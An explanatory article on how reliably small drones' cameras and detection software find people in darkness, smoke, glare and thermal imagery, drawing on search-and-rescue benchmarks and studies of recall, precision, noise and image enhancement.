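# How reliably small drones detect people at night, in smoke and behind walls

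## What does a drone's detection system do, and how is its reliability measured?

An airborne seeker is a sensor on an aircraft together with the software that searches the sensor's data. The term comes from missile guidance, but it also fits the equipment any small drone uses to find something, such as a lost hiker, a poacher or a gas leak. The sensor may be an ordinary camera, a thermal camera (which needs no light because it images the long-wave infrared radiation that objects emit), a microphone, a radar or a gas sensor. The software usually contains a detector, a program that marks objects of a given kind in the data and gives each mark a confidence score. Most modern detectors are neural networks trained on thousands of images in which people had drawn boxes around the objects.

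Rescue teams use these systems to search ground that would take days to cover on foot. Without a detector, somebody has to look through all the footage afterwards. Search teams commonly spend hours doing this, which they call "squinting" (Manzini and Murphy, *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, 2023). Police and armed forces also use these systems. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists a Pentagon system of 368 cameras on one large drone among the projects that started the field. Conservation groups use drones to watch for poachers, and the drone flown over Cyprus for *The MONET dataset* (Riz, Caraffa and colleagues) was built to catch looters at archaeological sites.

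Such a system can report a person who is not there (a false alarm) or fail to report one who is (a miss). An operator can check a false alarm on the screen and dismiss it, but a miss gives the operator nothing to check. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) describe this as a silent failure in *AegisBench*, a test of drone detectors under simulated disaster conditions, because a frame in which the detector missed everyone looks the same as a frame with no one in it.

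### Pixels on target

Light, heat radiation or sound leaves the person, and some of it reaches the aircraft. Foliage may block it and smoke may scatter it, and no later step can bring back a signal that never arrived. In a camera the lens then adds some blur, and the sensor divides the image into a grid of pixels, each of which records one value for its patch of ground. Detail much finer than the patch disappears. For a camera that points straight down, the width of that patch follows from similar triangles:

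ground size of a pixel = pixel pitch × height / focal length

Pixel pitch is the distance between neighbouring pixels on the chip. For a thermal camera with a pitch of 12 µm and a 13 mm lens, at a height of 60 m, one pixel covers 0.012 mm × 60 m / 13 mm, or about 5.5 cm of ground. An adult lying in the open, 1.7 m long and 0.5 m wide, covers about 31 by 9 pixels. At 120 m, the same person covers about 15 by 4.5 pixels, a quarter as many. But each frame then covers four times as much ground, roughly 71 by 57 m instead of 35 by 28 m with a sensor of 640 by 512 pixels. A standing person covers even fewer pixels, since only the head and shoulders show from directly overhead.

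Wilson (2024), in *Analysis of Thermal Cameras for Self-Driving Cars*, squares the same relation to get areas and calculates that a small standing adult at 64.5 m covers 621 pixels. His camera has the same pixel pitch but a 21.5 mm lens and a side-on view. The longer lens accounts for most of the difference from the about 280 pixels covered by the lying adult at 60 m, but it also narrows the field of view.

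A person can take up a tiny part of a drone's image. In the sea-rescue footage of *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026), one typical box around a person measures 23 by 26 pixels in a frame of 1920 by 1012, about 0.03% of the area. About half of the people in that test set (419 of 835) count as small by the usual convention, which means under 32 by 32 pixels.

How much an image can show depends on those pixels. Engineers use "detection" to mean judging that something is there, "recognition" to mean judging its class (a person and not a deer), and "identification" to mean judging which person, or which exact type of vehicle, it is. Detection needs the least detail, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it can therefore work from extreme heights, where a person may cover only several pixels. Recognition is harder. Riz and colleagues point out that a boulder and a person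 of the same size and temperature can have similar outlines in a distant thermal image. If a detector labels such an outline "person", the pixels may not support that label.

### What gets lost between the sensor and the screen

The sensor's signal varies continuously, and a converter rounds it to one of a fixed number of levels. Eight bits allow 256 levels, four bits 16 and two bits only 4. If a person differs from the background by less than one level, rounding may erase the difference. In *Comprehensive Analysis of the Object Detection Pipeline on UAVs*, Varga, Koch and Zell (2022) trained and tested several detectors on aerial images at each of these bit depths. Going from eight bits to four lowered mean average precision (mAP), a summary of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by about 3%. Going to two bits lowered it by about 41%.

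The drone then compresses the video, because a small radio link cannot carry it raw. It uses a codec such as H.264, H.265 or VP9, which *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (2024) compares for this purpose. These codecs save space by discarding detail. Varga and colleagues found that compressing still images as JPEGs reduced mAP by only 2.7% at quality 90 and 5.3% at quality 70, but those averages include large objects, which compression affects less. *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (2022) found that many small objects were detectable at light compression but not at heavy compression, while larger objects held up better. In *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are*, Qi, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested objects smaller than 16 by 16 pixels, which would include the lying adult at 120 m. Compression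 to about 0.2 bits per pixel cut average precision for these objects from 8.72 to 4.58 on a scale of 100. Even the uncompressed score is very low, so most of the difficulty existed before compression.

Some drones reduce the data they send further by transmitting only the parts of the image where an onboard detector has marked something. Part of the search then happens on the aircraft, where the detector can make errors. Qi and colleagues found that, at a common threshold setting, 41.5% of all the tiny objects lay in regions the drone would not have sent.

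The image may also shrink before the detector processes it. Many detectors take a fixed input, often 640 pixels wide, so a person in a 4K frame 3840 pixels wide shrinks to a sixth of their original width and height in pixels. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) filmed a walker from about 117 m and counted how often the person was among the software's 16 highest-scoring detections. The share was 1.8% when the frame was shrunk to 640 pixels and 91.7% when it was cut into 24 full-resolution tiles, which took 24 times the computation. At 9 m the result reversed (69.2% shrunk, 3.8% tiled), so neither setting was better at both heights. Their company paid for the study, which tested only one person, dressed in red on bright gravel, but the difference between the two settings is too large to attribute to chance.

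Software that must save power or bandwidth also skips material. *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), an earlier case study, describes a system that ran its detector on a third of the frames and sent only short reports. It reported one of four staged events in a car park. Two people handing something over never produced a usable track. A pickup truck stood in one place for the whole flight, and the software learned to treat a vehicle there as normal. A dark car was tracked and not dismissed as normal, but its evidence score peaked at 3.19, below the 3.81 needed for a report. After an error in how the tracker measured speed was corrected, the system reported nothing on that flight. One flight is not enough to establish a detection rate, but it shows that events can go unreported for different reasons that look the same to the operator. The system also sent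 a regular "heartbeat" signal, which lets an operator tell a lack of reports from a dead link but does not show whether the software could have found anything.

The operator is the last link and can lose a detection too, by dismissing a correct box or overlooking it among false ones.

### Recall, precision and the threshold

To score a detector, testers run it on images in which they already know where the people are. They usually decide what counts as a hit by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the detector's box and the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. An IoU of 0.5 or more normally counts as a hit. This is strict for small targets. If the true box is 31 by 9 pixels, a detector's box of the same size that is three pixels off along the shorter side scores exactly 0.5. If it is four pixels off, it counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even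 though the detection is still useful. On their public test images, Venkat and Anjali, in the study with the walker, instead accept any mark whose centre falls in or just outside the true box, so their percentages can't be compared directly with IoU-based ones.

With hits counted, two ratios follow:

recall = correct detections / people present

precision = correct detections / all detections reported

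One test by Vinaykumar and Kamasani illustrates both measures. On 862 clear-weather images with 1,097 people, a widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, had a recall of 0.879 and a precision of 0.967, or about 964 people found and 33 false alarms. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani added simulated sun glare on water, the detector found about 690 people (recall 0.629) and raised 655 false alarms (precision 0.513). Recall alone would not show that nearly half the detections were wrong. The two researchers write from a high school, but they have published their code and every result, so others can check the figures. Precision also depends on how rare people are in the area searched, so a test set full of people gives a higher precision than a search where people are few.

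Both ratios change with the confidence threshold, the score above which the system shows a detection. Lowering it lets the system find more people, but also makes it mistake more rocks for people. Venkat and Anjali tested a standard small detector, YOLO11n, on mountain-search images at two thresholds. It found 45.1% of the people with 0.87 false detections per frame at the stricter threshold, and 53.1% with 1.68 at the looser one. At two frames per second, that is roughly 100 false detections a minute at the stricter threshold and 200 at the looser one, though many of them may come from the same rock.

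Detectors score confidence on different scales, and a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani used the same rule and the same images to choose the best confidence threshold for each of three detectors, they got 0.99, 0.65 and 0.45. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and testers have to establish that separately.

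Average precision does not depend on choosing a single threshold. The tester lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. mAP is the mean of that area over all object classes, and the number in a name such as mAP50 gives the IoU rule. mAP helps diagnose a collapse in recall. If mAP stays high, the threshold is in the wrong place, but if mAP collapses too, no threshold will recover the missing detections. mAP is less useful to an operator, who flies with one threshold, and Manzini and Murphy complain that authors rarely publish the threshold they used.

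These figures measure how well a system detects people in single images. They don't give the chance of finding a missing person, because a drone films the same spot many times. Misses are far from independent, since frames taken moments apart are nearly identical and whatever hides a person in one probably hides them in the next. If misses were independent, a recall of 0.5 per frame would give a 99.9% chance of detecting the person at least once in ten frames.

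### Why a score holds only for the conditions of the test

A detector learns to use any feature that distinguished people from the background in its training images, even incidental ones such as soil colour. Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as the change from ground-level to aerial images. Nguyen and colleagues cite drops of 50% and 30% for two standard detectors from ordinary photographs to aerial ones.

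Even a change of site can lower a detector's accuracy. Riz and colleagues flew one thermal camera over two rural sites near Nicosia, a runway and a farm track. A detector trained on runway images scored an average precision of 87.5 out of 100 (at IoU 0.5) on new images of the runway. The same type of detector, trained on farm-track images, scored 50.7 on those runway images. Training on both sites raised the score to 84.0, but a rescue team seldom has labelled images of the area it has to search. A change of camera can lower accuracy even more. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), detectors tested on an unfamiliar dataset averaged between 0.027 and 0.705 mAP, depending on the dataset. The targets there were drones, so these values are weak evidence of how well detectors find people.

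A threshold set at one location also works less well at others. Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's threshold to allow a fixed number of false alarms at one location, and it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many at new locations. They also found that published test sets can hide this problem when they overlap with the training data. In one release of a mountain-search dataset, 66 of 103 test images were exact copies of training images. On a thermal dataset, their own small detector found 32.7% of people when training and test images came from the same recordings, but 12.3% when they came from different recordings. They call this comparison exploratory, and overlap may not explain the whole difference.

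Manzini and Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 frames from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who disappeared in Japan in April 2023. The detector had 78.6% precision and 84.0% recall on a standard benchmark, but in the search footage it routinely missed members of the search team who were in plain view, and it labelled rocks, bushes and branches as people. It marked something in 1,377 frames, and people checked every one. Wu-Murad was still missing when the study was published. Manzini and Murphy partly blame the training data, in which people often wear bright, clean clothes and stand in the open, while missing people are often muddy and tend to seek shelter. Detectors have improved since, but Venkat and Anjali cite a 2026 dataset from a police search over forest on which a much newer model, YOLOv12, also failed.

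Darkness is harsher still, and all three detectors in *AegisBench* found nobody in simulated dusk. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore want test reports to give recall and precision for each named condition, such as night, smoke or rain, at the threshold the system will use in flight, along with a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. For blur and rain, they also want the size in pixels of the image and of the people in it, because the same blur can affect datasets differently. In their tests, motion blur of the same length relative to the frame left recall between 0.33 and 0.48 on one dataset and at practically zero on the other, where the blur was several times longer relative to the people.

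## Why do visible-light cameras and night vision miss people in the dark?

A visible-light camera records the light that people and their surroundings reflect. Street lamps provide roughly a thousand times less light than daylight, and stars many millions of times less. Some people go undetected because the sensor collects too little light. Others appear faintly in the image, but the detection software misses them because it was trained on daylight pictures. A better camera can help with the first problem and better training with the second, but few tests show which problem caused a miss.

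### Photon noise

Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a pixel detects N photons on average during an exposure, the actual count varies from one exposure to the next with a standard deviation of √N. This variation, called photon noise or shot noise, comes from the light itself, so no sensor can avoid it. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the signal with it:

SNR = N / √N = √N

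A pixel that detects 10,000 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 100, and one that detects 100 photons has an SNR of 10. Photographers measure light in stops, each of which is a halving or doubling of the light. A loss of 4.47 stops leaves about 1/22 of the light, so the SNR falls by a factor of √22, or about 4.7.

The sensor's electronics add some noise of their own each time they read out a pixel. This read noise is the same in bright and dim light, so it hardly matters by day and matters a great deal at night. If its standard deviation is R, measured in photons, then

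SNR = N / √(N + R²)

The same loss of light lowers the SNR by a larger factor in a scene that was already dim. With R = 3, a pixel that detects 1,000 photons has an SNR of about 31, which falls to about 6 with 22 times less light, a factor of 5.1. A pixel that starts at 100 photons drops from 9.6 to 1.2, a factor of 7.8. *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two kinds of noise, one that grows with the light and one that stays constant, to turn daylight photographs into artificial night ones.

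Software can detect a person only if the person looks different from the ground. Suppose someone's clothes reflect 20% more light than the grass around them. If a grass pixel detects 100 photons, a clothing pixel detects 120, and the difference of 20 is larger than the noise of about 10. If the grass pixel detects only 4.5 photons, the difference is 0.9, which is smaller than the noise of 3.7, so no single pixel shows the person.

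Averaging over many pixels can still make the person detectable. The lying adult in the earlier thermal example covers 280 pixels, and averaging over that many reduces the noise by a factor of √280, or about 17. The person's contrast with the ground would then be four times the remaining noise. But the software would have to identify which pixels to average, and the averaging would erase the limbs and outline that distinguish a person from a pale rock. In dim light, a person who covers more pixels is easier to find, even if they are no better lit.

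### Exposure, blur and gain

A camera on a tripod can make up for dim light with a longer exposure. On a moving drone, a longer exposure smears the image:

blur in pixels = speed × exposure time / ground size of a pixel

*More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) describes a large set of labelled drone images, taken at 10 to 15 m/s with a camera that recorded 60 frames per second. Each frame can collect light for at most 1/60 of a second, and in that time the drone moves 17 to 25 cm. If each pixel covers 2 cm of ground, the image smears across 8 to 12 pixels. To keep the smear to one pixel at 10 m/s, the exposure can last only 1/500 of a second, which reduces the light by another three stops. Hovering removes the forward motion, but the drone then searches much less ground. A gimbal, the motorised mount that holds the camera level, cancels most of the aircraft's rotation but doesn't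 correct for forward motion.

Researchers who collect night images usually try to keep motion blur out of them. For *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) photographed a closed test track from a car by day and by night. They drove at about 9 miles per hour to avoid blur, and at night they lowered the camera from ten frames per second to six to allow longer exposures. The drone images filmed at 10 to 15 m/s exclude visibly blurred frames. Such images contain the noise of a night flight but little of its blur, so a detector's score on them may be too high.

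Blur alone can make a detector fail. In the high-altitude rescue photographs that Vinaykumar and Kamasani used, most people cover an area between 32 by 32 and 96 by 96 pixels. A simulated smear of 36 pixels, their mildest setting, reduced recall to between 0.003 and 0.107, depending on the detector.

Instead of using a long exposure, the camera can use high gain, which amplifies the signal after the pixel has collected it. Gain amplifies the photon noise by the same factor, so the image gets brighter but its SNR stays about the same, although gain does help against noise that arises later in the electronics. The camera can also merge neighbouring pixels. Four merged pixels collect four times the light and at least double the SNR, but the person then covers a quarter as many pixels. Noise-reduction software also smooths away small, faint details, which may include a distant person.

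### Street lamps and deep shadow

Each pixel can hold only a limited charge, and once it is full it records white regardless of any further light. The ratio of the largest signal a pixel can hold to its read noise is the sensor's dynamic range. With room for 10,000 electrons and a read noise of 3, the range is about 3,300 to 1, or nearly 12 stops. A night street with a bare lamp in front of an unlit yard can easily exceed that. An exposure short enough for the lamp leaves the yard too faint to distinguish from the read noise, while one long enough for the yard turns the lamp into a white patch, which light scattered in the lens spreads over its surroundings. A car's headlights can also make automatic exposure darken the whole frame just as someone comes into view.

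*Unsupervised Ultra-High-Resolution UAV Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2025) presents 1,000 real low-light drone photographs and lists uneven lighting among the main difficulties of aerial images. One part of a frame can be well exposed while another is unusable. A detector may find everybody under the lamps and nobody a few metres away, and the boxes on the screen would make it look as if it were working. Some cameras combine a short and a long exposure to capture a wider range of brightness, but on a moving drone the two images don't line up exactly.

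### Image intensifiers and near-infrared lamps

An image intensifier, the tube inside many night-vision goggles, amplifies light before it reaches the eye or camera. Photons strike a coated surface, the photocathode, and release electrons from it. A voltage drives these electrons through a thin plate full of microscopic channels, where each one knocks more electrons from the walls. The electrons then hit a phosphor screen, which glows brightly enough for an eye or a small camera to see. One initial electron may become thousands, so the read noise of a camera behind the screen hardly matters.

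Image-intensifier tubes are still limited by photon noise. The photocathode converts only some of the photons into electrons, and the tube amplifies the random variation in their number along with the image, so the picture sparkles on a dark, overcast night. The tube also loses colour and some fine detail, and bright lamps get a halo that can hide whatever is next to them. In a windowless building with no lights on, the tube has no light to amplify.

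A near-infrared lamp supplies the missing light. Silicon sensors respond to wavelengths slightly longer than the eye can see, up to about 1,000 nanometres, so a camera without the usual infrared-blocking filter can use such a lamp. The main limit is distance, because the beam spreads and the ground receives a quarter of the light when the drone doubles its height. A lamp that is just adequate at 20 m delivers 1/36 of that light at 120 m. Smoke, dust and rain in the beam also reflect light straight back into the lens. In near-infrared, leaves look bright and many dark fabrics look pale. For a detector trained on ordinary colour photographs, this is a domain shift even when the picture is sharp.

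Intensifiers and near-infrared lamps both depend on reflected light. Thermal cameras do not, though they fail in other ways.

### Three detectors in simulated darkness

Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran the most systematic test of how poor light affects rescue detectors. They used two public image sets. HERIDAL has 101 test photographs of wilderness, taken from high altitude and showing 337 people. SARD, the source of the earlier glare example, has frames from lower-flying drones, in which actors play injured or lost people. The researchers altered copies of every image to simulate three severities of each of nine conditions: glare on water, muddy water, standing floodwater, smoke, firelight, rain, motion blur, low light and dust.

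They then ran three detectors with different designs. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, YOLOv11 does both in one pass, and RT-DETR is a transformer, a network that relates all parts of the image to one another. All three had been trained only on clear images. For each detector and image set, the researchers chose one confidence threshold using clear images and then kept it fixed, as a rescue team would have to in flight.

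To simulate low light, they darkened each image by 1.60, 2.94 or 4.47 stops, shifted the colours towards blue and added both kinds of noise. The table gives the resulting recall.

| Image set and detector | Clear | 1.60 stops darker | 2.94 stops darker | 4.47 stops darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN | 0.745 | 0.451 | 0.110 | 0.000 |
| HERIDAL, RT-DETR | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
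| HERIDAL, YOLOv11 | 0.769 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SARD, Faster R-CNN | 0.879 | 0.419 | 0.077 | 0.000 |
| SARD, RT-DETR | 0.888 | 0.260 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| SARD, YOLOv11 | 0.891 | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

At 1.60 stops, the detector clearly causes some of the misses. Faster R-CNN still found 45% of the people on HERIDAL, while RT-DETR found nobody in the same images, so those people were visible. RT-DETR had the highest recall of the three detectors on the same photographs in clear light, so a good daylight score is weak evidence of good performance at dusk.

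At 4.47 stops, no detector found anyone. A lower threshold would not have helped, because mAP was also close to zero (at most 0.010). Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 on SARD twice more from different random starting points and got zero both times. With none of SARD's 1,097 people found, true recall is unlikely to be much above 0.3%, though it may not be exactly zero.

The darkest setting is harsher than 4.47 stops suggests. Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare it to dim dusk, but they also raised the noise at each step, whereas a real sensor at a fixed gain has constant read noise. On a scale where a full pixel is 1, a mid-grey surface has a value of about 0.2 in the clear image and 0.009 after the darkening. The published read noise at this level is 0.028, about three times the signal. A real pixel that detected 5,000 photons by day would still detect about 225 after the same loss of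 light, with an SNR near 15. The zeros therefore come from a very noisy image, closer to a real night than to an underexposed daylight photograph. Vinaykumar and Kamasani leave open whether dimming, noise or the blue tint had the largest effect.

### Why an operator would not notice

As images degrade, a detector can miss more people while still placing its remaining boxes well, so there are no misplaced boxes to alert the operator. Vinaykumar and Kamasani looked at people whom a detector had found in both the clear and the degraded version of an image, and compared the two boxes. For YOLOv11 on SARD, the agreement between the boxes never fell below 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 across all nine conditions, while recall fell from 0.89 to zero. In low light, the number of people found in both versions fell from 202 to 8 to none as the image darkened.

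The operator therefore gets no warning that the detector is failing. As the light fades, the operator sees fewer and fewer boxes, all of them plausible, and then none. Strong blur on HERIDAL was an exception because the few remaining boxes drifted. The researchers suggest that the drone measure the ambient light and warn the operator when it is too low for the detector. That would be cheap, but one reading for the whole scene would miss a dark yard next to a lit street.

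### From simulated to real darkness

The study is a preprint and simulates darkness, so its check on real images matters. Vinaykumar and Kamasani took the 300 darkest images from part of VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs, and confirmed by eye that each showed dusk or night. YOLOv11, trained on SARD, found 2 of the 759 people VisDrone's annotators had marked in these images.

Darkness may not be the main cause of this result. The annotators had marked these people, so most of them must have been visible to a careful human, and a lack of light alone can't explain why the detector did badly. The VisDrone scenes are urban and lit by lamps, and the people in them differ in size and surroundings from the actors in SARD, so the detector might have done badly on the same streets at noon. The researchers did not run it on daytime VisDrone images, and they name this as the first check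 to add.

They also tried to improve the detectors by retraining them on SARD, with each training image included once unaltered and once darkened by 1.60 or 2.94 stops. On test images darkened by 4.47 stops, more than any in training, recall rose from zero to 0.121 for Faster R-CNN, 0.059 for RT-DETR and 0.188 for YOLOv11, so even the darkest images still contained some information about the people. YOLOv11's mAP rose to 0.368, about twice its recall, so it was also marking many people with scores below its threshold. A lower threshold would have shown more of them, along with more false alarms.

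The retraining also affected recall in the other simulated conditions. On average, it rose by 0.037 for Faster R-CNN but fell by 0.019 for YOLOv11 and 0.043 for RT-DETR. On the real night images, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people instead of 2. Training on artificial darkness evidently does not prepare a detector for a real city at night, at least in this form and with this training set.

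### Training on real night images

A more direct remedy is to train detectors on real night images, which researchers have started to collect from drones. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* includes 10,004 images, 3,883 of them from night flights, and people are one of the labelled classes. Such images contain the lamps, shadows and sensor noise that a simulation may get wrong. However, annotators can only mark people they can see, so the labels leave out anyone hidden in deep shadow. Recall measured on real night images is therefore the share of visible people detected, which will usually be higher than the share of all the people present.

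Labelled night images are also scarce, and *AMIEOD* (2026) reviews ways to work with fewer of them. Some researchers adapt a daytime detector using night images. Others train a detector together with a network that adjusts each image's brightness and contrast to improve detection rather than appearance. The simplest method is to brighten the image with separate software and then run an ordinary detector on it.

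### Does brightening the image first help?

The bridge study by Wang and colleagues gives the clearest positive result from a drone. They trained a detector on well-lit photographs of eight kinds of bridge damage, such as cracks and rust, and then left it unchanged. They also trained an enhancement network to restore artificially darkened photographs. On 200 real night photographs from inspection flights, enhancement raised mAP at 50% overlap from 0.123 to 0.252. The score improved for every kind of damage, but for cracks it only rose from 0.050 to 0.125.

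In their test on artificially darkened images, the same detector scored 0.310 without enhancement, 0.492 with it and 0.772 on the original well-lit photographs, so enhancement recovered about 40% of the loss. Another enhancement method, DarkIR, hardly changed this detector's score (0.314) and lowered a smaller one's from 0.327 to 0.310. Cracks and rust don't move, so a drone can hover in front of them, but a team searching a hillside for a person can't keep a drone in one place for long.

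In the driving study by Wang and colleagues, five of the six enhancement methods made a standard YOLOv11 detector worse at detecting cars in real night images. Its average precision was 0.316 without enhancement and between 0.161 and 0.309 with those five methods. Only SNR-Aware raised it, to 0.363. A version of the detector that they had tuned on daytime images of the track scored 0.166 at night, and SNR-Aware raised that to 0.550.

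The enhancement network behind that last, large gain had trained on matched day and night pictures from the same drives as the test images, so it could have learned what this particular track looks like by day. After further training for another dataset, SNR-Aware raised a camera-only detector's average precision on that dataset's night images from 0.134 to just 0.148, though the researchers enhanced only one of the six camera views.

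*A review of advancements in low-light image enhancement using deep learning* (2025) is more favourable and concludes that recent methods have significantly improved the performance of vision software. Much of the evidence in this field comes from researchers comparing their own new method with older ones, which tends to favour the new method. The kind of training data also seems to matter. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) compared a simple network with 21 other methods on real dark photographs taken from the ground. The simple network gave the best detection scores. It had been trained on images in which darkness and noise were simulated in the sensor's raw data, before the camera processed it.

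### Can enhancement invent detail?

Processing cannot add information about the scene that the sensor did not record. Enhancing a dark image can make faint information easier for a detector to use, for example by matching the brightness and contrast of the images the detector was trained on. Any detail the enhancement network adds is a guess based on its own training images.

Some of these guesses are wrong. Wang and colleagues compared enhanced night images of the test track with real daytime photographs of the same spots. ControlNet, which builds on an image generator, scored best on three of four automatic measures of how good a picture looks. But it came last of the five methods when the images were compared with the daytime photographs. They attribute this partly to hallucination, meaning content that was not in the scene. An operator who saw only the enhanced picture would have no reason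 to distrust it.

The errors can reach the detector's output. *Towards Perfection* (2025), a paper on another enhancement method, shows a detector labelling a crumpled piece of paper as a cat after three rival methods had processed the photograph. This single picture was chosen to promote a competing method, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

In the bridge study, enhancement raised the share of pixels that lie on an edge from 1.55% to 4.07%. This increase was meant to show success, but Wang and colleagues warn that some of the new edges may be amplified noise. Software that brightens shadows may also turn already bright areas around lamps white. *Unifying Amplitude-Phase Coupling and Reliable Endogenous Priors for Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) describes this overexposure as a fault of other methods that its own method reduces.

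A network that removes noise may also smooth a faint person into the ground, and for a search team this opposite error may be worse. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Teaching in adverse scenes* that restoring foggy drone images as a separate step often does little for detection and can remove fine detail. The bridge and driving studies report only average precision, so they do not show how many real objects an operator would miss at a fixed threshold.

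### Smoke, dust and glare

Smoke and dust weaken the light from the ground and add light of their own. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated both with a standard formula:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t)

Here J is the brightness of the clear scene, t is the share of its light that gets through, A is the brightness of the haze, and I is what the camera records. If t is 0.25, as in the thickest smoke tested, the difference in brightness between a person and the ground shrinks to a quarter of what it is in the clear scene. A longer exposure brightens the haze as much as the person. The table shows the range of recall across the three detectors for each of the nine conditions at the highest severity.

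| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.745–0.792 | 0.879–0.891 |
| Glare on water | 0.614–0.682 | 0.629–0.666 |
| Standing floodwater | 0.326–0.472 | 0.459–0.495 |
| Smoke | 0.148–0.407 | 0.303–0.391 |
| Firelight | 0.086–0.401 | 0.099–0.407 |
| Muddy water | 0.024–0.163 | 0.074–0.191 |
| Dust | 0.071–0.104 | 0.050–0.160 |
| Rain | 0.003–0.056 | 0.778–0.855 |
| Motion blur | 0.000–0.003 | 0.329–0.478 |
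| Low light | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Dust was worse than smoke for every detector, at every severity and on both image sets, although the two left almost the same overall contrast. A single figure for visibility or contrast is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector will work. The simulated dust was browner and patchier than the smoke and had visible grains, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test which of these differences mattered. The large gap between the two image sets in rain arises partly because they scaled the rain streaks, like the motion blur, to the size of the frame and not to the people in it.

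All of this haze was artificial, and each condition occurred alone. A real smoke plume can block the view completely, and a fire at night combines smoke, darkness and strong light.

Most of the loss in detection may also occur before haze becomes thick. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added simulated fog at ten densities to images of drones filmed from the ground. The detector's mAP, averaged over several overlap rules, fell by 96% from clear air to the thickest fog, with most of the drop between light and moderate fog. Training on foggy images raised mAP by up to 0.320 but lowered the clear-sky score by 9.1%, and mAP still collapsed in the thickest fog. The simulated fog was densest in the middle of the frame, where most of the drones were, so detection may not decline in exactly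 the same way in real fog or for people on the ground.

Glare was the only condition in the benchmark that produced false alarms in large numbers. In the earlier example, they rose from 33 to 655, or from about one for every 26 images to three for every four. An operator would notice this and could distrust the detector over sunlit water, but the false alarms would still take time to check and would distract from the people the detector missed.

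## What does thermal imaging add at night, and when does it fail?

A thermal camera works in the dark because it records the radiation that people and their surroundings emit, whereas ordinary cameras and image intensifiers need some light. The person must still stand out from the background, and in a thermal image that contrast comes mostly from differences in temperature. A rock that has been in the sun all day, or a warm sea, can be close enough to a person's temperature to hide them completely.

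### How heat becomes an image

Objects at outdoor temperatures emit radiation mostly at wavelengths around 10 micrometres, about twenty times longer than those of visible light. Total emission rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so skin at 33 °C emits about 27% more than an equally good emitter at 15 °C. Small drones usually carry an uncooled sensor, a grid of tiny plates whose electrical resistance changes as radiation warms them slightly.

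Emissivity, written ε, compares a surface's emission with that of a perfect emitter at the same temperature. Skin has an emissivity of about 0.98, and most clothing, soil, leaves and brick exceed 0.9, but polished metal can fall below 0.1. An opaque surface that emits poorly reflects well, so the camera also receives radiation from elsewhere:

signal = t × [ε × B(T) + (1 − ε) × B(T_s)] + (1 − t) × B(T_a)

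B(T) is the emission of a perfect emitter at the object's temperature T. T_s is the temperature of whatever the surface reflects, t is the share of the radiation that gets through the air, and T_a is the air temperature. Like the haze formula for visible light, this one adds a signal from the air to a weakened signal from the scene.

Manufacturers state a thermal camera's sensitivity as its noise-equivalent temperature difference, which is the temperature difference that changes the signal as much as the sensor's own noise does. For uncooled drone cameras, it is commonly around 0.05 °C. If a person is 3 °C warmer than the grass, the difference is sixty times larger than that, so sensor noise is rarely why a thermal camera misses someone.

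### Why a person may not stand out

The temperature of the ground usually varies by far more than 0.05 °C. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) therefore measures contrast as a signal-to-clutter ratio, which is the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the surroundings, divided by the standard deviation of the surroundings' brightness. The paper studied HIT-UAV, a public collection of thermal drone images from streets, car parks and school grounds. In about a third of the images the ratio was below 1.3, which means that the person's brightness differed from the background average by little more than the typical variation within the background.

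*Requirements and Limitations of Thermal Drones for Effective Search and Rescue* (Burke, McWhirter and colleagues, 2019) describes drone flights over volunteers from the local rescue team at Morecambe Bay, north-west England, on a cool September day. One volunteer stood in water up to the shoulders. Others lay in long grass or between the rocks of a sea wall, or hid under trees. Their average temperatures in the thermal images were between 10 and 23 °C, far below body temperature, because clothing holds heat in and skin cools in cold air. They were still about 5 to 9 °C warmer than their surroundings. The volunteer among the rocks was very hard to make out in the colour image but appeared bright in the thermal one.

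Flying higher reduces this contrast, because a pixel that contains both person and ground records a blend of their temperatures. If someone 8 °C warmer than the ground fills half a pixel, the pixel reads only 4 °C warmer than the ground. The volunteer on the sea wall appeared 8.6 °C warmer than the rocks from 50 m and 5.4 °C warmer from 100 m.

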